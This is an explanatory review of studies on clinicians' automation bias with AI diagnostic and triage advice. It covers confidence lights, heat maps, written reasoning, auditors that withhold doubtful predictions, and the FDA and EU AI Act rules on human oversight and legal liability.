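In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence signal with 72 physicians. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. In the team's 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. In the 2026 trial, both groups received the flawed recommendations, but only one received help spotting them.

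That help consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was the same figure for every case, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, explains how the light works. Three language models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state their confidence in the recommendation, and the software takes the mean:

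c = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

The light is red if c, the mean of the three models' ratings, is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if c is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models give 100%. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, so the light is red. But if two models give 95%, the light is red only if the third gives less than 50%, so the mean can easily hide a low rating from one model.

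If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. But the interval is wide, so the true effect could be very small.

The trial also can't show which cue produced the gain, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. A benchmark figure can make physicians more sceptical in general, while a light can direct their doubts to particular cases. General scepticism is likely to help in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. Suppose physicians would be right about 70% of cases alone but accept every recommendation, and the benchmark figure makes them fall back on their own judgment in one case in five. In 100 cases with 50 wrong recommendations, they would set aside ten wrong ones and get seven of those cases right. They would also set aside ten right ones and get three of those cases wrong, for a net gain of four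 correct judgments.

If ten in 100 recommendations were wrong, the same scepticism would gain 1.4 correct answers and lose 5.4, a net loss of four. A hospital with a good model might therefore want the light without the benchmark figure. Researchers would need four groups to test this: one shown neither cue, one shown only the light, one shown only the figure, and one shown both.

The light can't warn of an error that all the checking models miss. If each of the three misses 20% of wrong recommendations, the share that all three miss is 0.8% if their mistakes are independent (0.2³ = 0.008) and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Shared mistakes are likely in triage, since all six models that Srirag and colleagues tested under-triaged level 1 patients. If nobody has recorded how fast the 59-year-old woman's headache came on, no checking model can use that information, and all three may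 rate a suggestion of level 3 highly.

The trial may have made checking look easier than it is. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three checkers, but it was checking for errors that the researchers had inserted. A model will probably detect those more readily than errors it made itself.

A reassuring light could also make nurses check less carefully. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong suggestions, and nurses without a signal catch 40 of them. If a light turns red for 50 of the 100 and nurses catch 35 of those, they need to catch only five of the other 50, or 10%, to do as well as before. But if the checkers make many of the same errors as the adviser, the light might turn red for only 30. If nurses catch 21 of those, they must catch 19 of the other 70, or 27%, to do as well as before. The benefit would disappear if their catch rate for those 70 fell from the usual 40% to 27%.

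The strict rule for green limits this danger, and the plan kept the usual safety warnings on green cases. But if green is rare, physicians may start to treat orange as the all-clear. Measuring this would require many cases in which the advice is wrong and the light isn't red, and with six cases per physician, few can be of this kind.

### Heat maps and a biased model

When AI advice comes with an explanation, the clinician still has to check the advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). All of them saw an AI model's ratings, and half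 also saw heat maps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

Clinicians were accurate about 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with models deliberately trained to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not a significant improvement.

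Some of these heat maps highlighted the patient's bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. That should have warned participants of the bias, but nearly 67% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased. A heat map also shows which part of the image mattered but not why. A sentence such as "rated high because the patient is 84" might have exposed the bias more clearly.

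### Explanations on the intensive care screen

In the simulated intensive care ward where doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses, each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen: examples from the training data, the values the model gave to different doses, predicted mortality, and the patient features that counted most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied where 19 of these doctors looked.

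When the advice was unsafe, the doctors looked at the screen more, and almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 75 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was safe and 94 when it was unsafe, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors had been using the explanations to work out what was wrong, they would presumably have looked at them more.

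This is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect. Ninety-four is about 25% more than 75, not far from the 37% increase for the whole screen, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference. The experiment also can't show whether one of the four explanations would have worked better alone, because all four appeared together.

The doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful (3.2 out of 4), but their ratings of individual explanations did not match how much they looked at each one. The antibiotic prescribers rarely opened explanations.

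### When written reasons helped

Written reasons helped more when Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). A brief answer raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a brief answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

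Part of that difference comes from better advice. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, with 80% of its diagnoses right compared with 75% for brief answers. If radiologists are 50 percentage points more likely to be correct with right advice than with wrong advice, one extra right diagnosis in 20 raises their accuracy by 2.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct and still found an advantage for reasoning, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 (interval 1.1 to 2.5). But reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with brief answers.

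When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. This casts doubt on the researchers' belief that reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. If radiologists had been checking the diagnosis against the reasoning, errors should have made them less likely to agree. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it named and paid little attention to the rest.

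Specialists also benefited in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). The 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and the improvement did not depend on their experience. The explanations may have helped because a dermatologist can compare them with the mole in the picture.

### Lay people and physicians

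In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how explanations affected people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Participants saw its answer and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

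| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations came out ahead because the AI was right five times out of six. If it is right with probability q, they do better than the bare answer when

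q × (13.4 − 8.6) > (1 − q) × (21.1 − 14.6)

which means when q is above about 0.58. This is only a rough threshold, because the overall differences between formats were not significant. It also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.1 points more than the written explanation did, but that difference was not significant either. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nonetheless reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

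Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to the AI, but her score stays the same.

The study also classes participants as deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong, so weaker diagnosticians will seem more deferential even if they aren't. Physicians had two or three such cases each. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each would meet the definition about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5) without looking at the AI. This may also explain why 320 medical students, who did the same task, seemed more deferential than the physicians.

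The randomized comparisons within the physician group are more informative. The share of physicians classed as deferential rose most, by 19 percentage points, when they saw the written explanation before giving their own answer. But with written explanations, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). That could be useful in triage, where a nurse who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

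The wider literature is also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

A triage explanation can also list only facts that someone has entered. For the woman with the headache, it might read "level 3: normal heart rate, normal breathing, pain six out of ten". The nurse can check all three and find them correct. But how quickly the pain began, which would change the level, is missing from both the explanation and the model's assessment because nobody entered it.

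### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably spot wrong advice, the software could withhold it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this idea on emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. They trained a second model, called an auditor, on the first model's errors or uncertainty. When the auditor predicts that the first model is likely to be wrong or unusually uncertain about a new patient, the screen shows no prediction.

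In the triage task, the first model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In a second task, it predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records but simulated their responses to advice. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20% of warnings about other patients, and never accepted advice that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

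The table gives the AUC (higher is better). The last column covers three kinds of auditor.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All advice shown | Doubtful advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

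At discharge, the clinicians performed better than the model. Seeing all of its advice lowered their performance to roughly the model's level, and withholding doubtful advice prevented most or all of that decline. In triage, the model performed better than the clinicians, and withholding advice removed at least half of the improvement that showing all of it would have brought. A department with a good triage model would therefore do better to show all of the advice than to use these auditors.

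An auditor can also withhold too much advice. When the researchers repeated the tests with an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, one auditor's triage results were identical to those of the clinicians alone, so it seems to have withheld almost all the useful advice.

The auditors look for unreliable predictions rather than unfair ones, and Brown and colleagues measured fairness afterwards. For two groups of patients, A and B, their measure is

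unfairness = ½ |TPR_A − TPR_B| + ½ |FPR_A − FPR_B|

TPR is the share of patients with the outcome whom the clinicians or the model correctly identify, and FPR is the share of patients without it whom they wrongly flag. Suppose a department escalates 80% of critically ill older patients and 70% of critically ill younger ones. Among patients who are not critically ill, it escalates 20% of the older and 14% of the younger. The unfairness is the average of the two gaps, 10 and 6 points, which is 8 points. The researchers added up the results for race, age and sex. With the realistic models, withholding doubtful advice was often fairer than showing all of it.

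Withholding advice could still create a new kind of unfairness. If a model does badly for one group of patients, the auditor may withhold most of its advice about them. That protects them from its errors but leaves them without the help other patients get. Brown and colleagues did not find this in their data, but they did not test a deliberately biased model.

### What clinicians make of silence

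The simulation assumed that clinicians who see no advice decide as they would without any software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of these, or none.

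Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all of the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. On these difficult decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when the model deferred, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice.

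The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. The rule for withholding predictions was also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses. A real auditor would miss some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

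Other explanations are possible. The screen still showed predictions for the other conditions, and a clinician who saw a high score for heart failure may have stopped looking for pneumonia. This is less likely when the AI gives only a single triage level. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

Withholding advice would be especially confusing in a department that shows advice only when it differs from the nurse's level. A blank screen there normally means that the model's level matches hers. If the department adds an auditor, a blank screen can also mean that the model's advice was too unreliable to show. The nurse may then feel reassured about the woman with the headache when the software has no useful advice about her. The screen should at least distinguish the two cases, although the experiment suggests that a clear message won't fully solve the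 problem.

Withholding some advice may also change how clinicians treat the rest. Brown and colleagues warn that people might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or learn that those shown are probably right and check them less. Checking less would become dangerous if the patients or the model's performance changed and nobody updated the auditor.

### Training in AI use

There is much less evidence about training clinicians than about changing what they see on the screen. The physicians in the 2025 trial had all taken a 20-hour course and still did much worse when the recommendations contained errors. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, concludes from the result that even AI-trained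 physicians are susceptible to automation bias. That is a fair conclusion, but the course may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether it did.

The traffic-light trial has the same gap. Its plan required at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's answers, so the 7.6-point improvement was in addition to any benefit from training. At least for these physicians, a change to the screen could reduce errors that remained after training.

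Even less evidence supports shorter courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a chatbot exercise, and notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. The box that clinicians ticked before the model deferred to them was a very brief form of training, and they still undertreated patients.

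Training in the clinical task itself may protect people more against wrong advice. In the German wound study, participants with certified wound-care training were less likely than the others to agree with it. But they had chosen that training and may have been more careful to begin with.

A fair test would randomly assign triage nurses to a course on AI errors or an equally long course on dangerous conditions that are easy to miss, then give both groups the same wrong AI suggestions. The clinical course might well help the woman with the headache more, because it would teach the nurse to ask how quickly the pain began regardless of what the AI suggested.

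## Regulation and legal liability

The experiments varied how specific the advice was and how much time clinicians had to consider it. In the United States, both factors also help determine whether decision support software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals, including nurses. It must also let them review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

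Software that fails any condition is a device. Hospitals can still use it, but the FDA can require the developer to get clearance or approval first. In 2022 the agency published nonbinding guidance on how it interprets the conditions, and it revised that guidance in January 2026.

### One answer or several

Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a list of treatment options could meet the third condition, even if the software ranked them, because the clinician still had to choose. The condition excluded any "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which the FDA said included a risk score for a disease or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. A developer therefore couldn't meet the condition simply by replacing a recommendation with a flag or a score, although the crisis-call experiment found that flags had less influence than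 recommendations.

The FDA justified this rule by pointing to automation bias. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and cited a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings on time-critical decision support.

Later experiments give little support to the idea that lists are safer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists matched its first choice much more often with a ranked list than with a brief answer, although the model erred on different cases in the two formats. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw two or three options to consider did not choose better treatments than those who saw one recommendation. A developer could change "level 2" to "level 2, then level 3" and come closer to meeting the 2022 rule without making the nurse's judgment any more independent.

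### What the FDA changed in 2026

The table compares that text with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single specific output | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Count as a specific output | No general statement; a score for future cardiovascular events can qualify for non-enforcement, but not one for the next 24 hours |
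| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and increases with urgency | Only the claim about urgency remains |
| Routine vital signs | No specific statement | Readings from separate visits generally don't count as a signal pattern, which would make the software a device |

The FDA issued the revision on January 6 and corrected it on January 29. The first version still referred to time-critical decisions under the third condition, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The corrected version removed the reference.

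The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental shift. It probably changes very little for triage. Under the FDA's interpretation, software that recommends level 2 for the 59-year-old woman with the headache would fail the fourth condition, because a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The new non-enforcement policy wouldn't apply, because it covers only software that meets the other conditions.

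Neither version uses an emergency department acuity tool as an example, so this is an inference. But both treat sepsis alerts as devices, along with software that decides whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major centre. In the 2026 text's examples, software that recommends a single care pathway for chronic back pain can qualify for non-enforcement, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury can't, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

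The FDA's claim about urgency is better supported than its claim about single answers, but it is too general. The timed experiments suggest that time pressure increases reliance mainly when the advice comes first, a distinction the guidance does not make.

The fourth condition also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will do so. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, and the 2026 version of its guidance adds that developers should avoid overloading users with information. Such an account might make clinicians less likely to ignore good advice, since some trauma specialists rejected recommendations because they didn't know how the system had been trained. It seems less likely to help them spot bad advice, since antibiotic prescribers rarely opened the explanations, and heat maps did little to protect clinicians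 from biased models.

A more promising FDA recommendation is that the software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data. For the woman with the headache, the screen could show "speed of onset not recorded" next to a suggestion of level 3, which would prompt the nurse to ask about it. None of the experiments described so far tested this kind of notice, and it would work only if the developer had included speed of onset among the expected inputs.

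### Triage and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates triage software according to its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. Triage software can fall under this entry whether it presents its advice as a risk score, a flag or a recommendation.

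The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only improve the result of a completed human task. A developer might claim this exemption for software that shows its advice after the nurse has recorded a triage level. The claim would probably fail because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and EU law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health.

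Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so it covers both forms of advice in the crisis-call experiment.

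Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Nevada nurse whose supervisor ordered him to follow a sepsis protocol lacked that authority, so a rule requiring it addresses his problem more directly than a warning about bias does.

None of these duties applies to triage software yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

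Triage software can belong to both categories, since many triage tools are also medical devices. Under the amendment's recitals, the provider should then follow the assessment procedure in the medical device rules, but that doesn't determine which date applies. Preparing for December 2027 is safer. The rules could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend how the AI Act lists medical device law.

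The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Developers therefore still have no finished European standard for effective oversight of triage tools.

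The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. It is unclear whether this will harm patients, because none of the trials described so far compared clinicians with and without AI training.

### How mock jurors judge an override

A clinician who is free to override advice may still worry about a lawsuit. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had about 1,300 US adults act as jurors. Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table gives the share who sided with the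 patient.

| AI's role | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. They were not significantly more lenient when the AI had also missed it than when there was no AI.

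In triage, this would push nurses mostly toward greater urgency. Suppose the software recommends level 2 for the woman with the headache, the nurse assigns level 3, and the woman turns out to have a bleed. The hospital's record will show that the software was right. If the nurse accepts level 2 and the headache is a migraine, the woman has no reason to sue, and another patient who waited longer as a result will probably never know why. Fear of liability thus gives the nurse a reason to accept advice to escalate even when she doubts it, but little reason to accept a suggestion of level 4 for a patient who worries her.

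Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient. A nurse who dismissed an unreliable sepsis alert could use such figures in her defence. Hospitals that measure their software's error rates would therefore help staff defend reasonable overrides as well as decide when to make them.

An earlier experiment suggests that the content of the advice matters too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of blame compared with rejecting it. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting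 the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. Participants seemed to value both standard care and following the AI's advice.

These experiments measure the opinions of individuals who read a short summary. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many malpractice claims never reach them. The defendants in the experiments were also doctors, whereas a US hospital is usually liable for the negligence of nurses it employs. A triage nurse may worry more about discipline than about a jury, as the cancer nurse in California did. Still, clinicians may respond to the risk they imagine. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment may have done so when they believed the AI's result would stay on file.

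### Whether the right to override protects patients

The Canadian nurses changed computed triage levels and the intensive care doctors stopped extreme doses, which is some evidence for giving clinicians a right to override advice. But that right helps only if clinicians notice that the advice is wrong, and those in the German wound study often accepted wrong answers they were free to reject.

A requirement for human oversight could leave most of a model's errors in place even if every hospital obeyed it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model suggests the wrong urgency level for 100 patients. Nurses recognise 40 of the errors, but fear of discipline or a lawsuit stops them from correcting 10 of those, so 30 patients get the right level. A rule that gives nurses full authority to override the model could raise that to 40, but it would not help the other 60 patients, whose nurses see no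 reason to object.

Regulators could instead ask developers to show how many errors nurses catch. The FDA already notes that developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. For a triage tool, such a test could present a queue of patients with some suggestions wrong by one level. The test should also count the correct suggestions that nurses reject, since a tool could otherwise pass by making nurses distrust everything it recommends.
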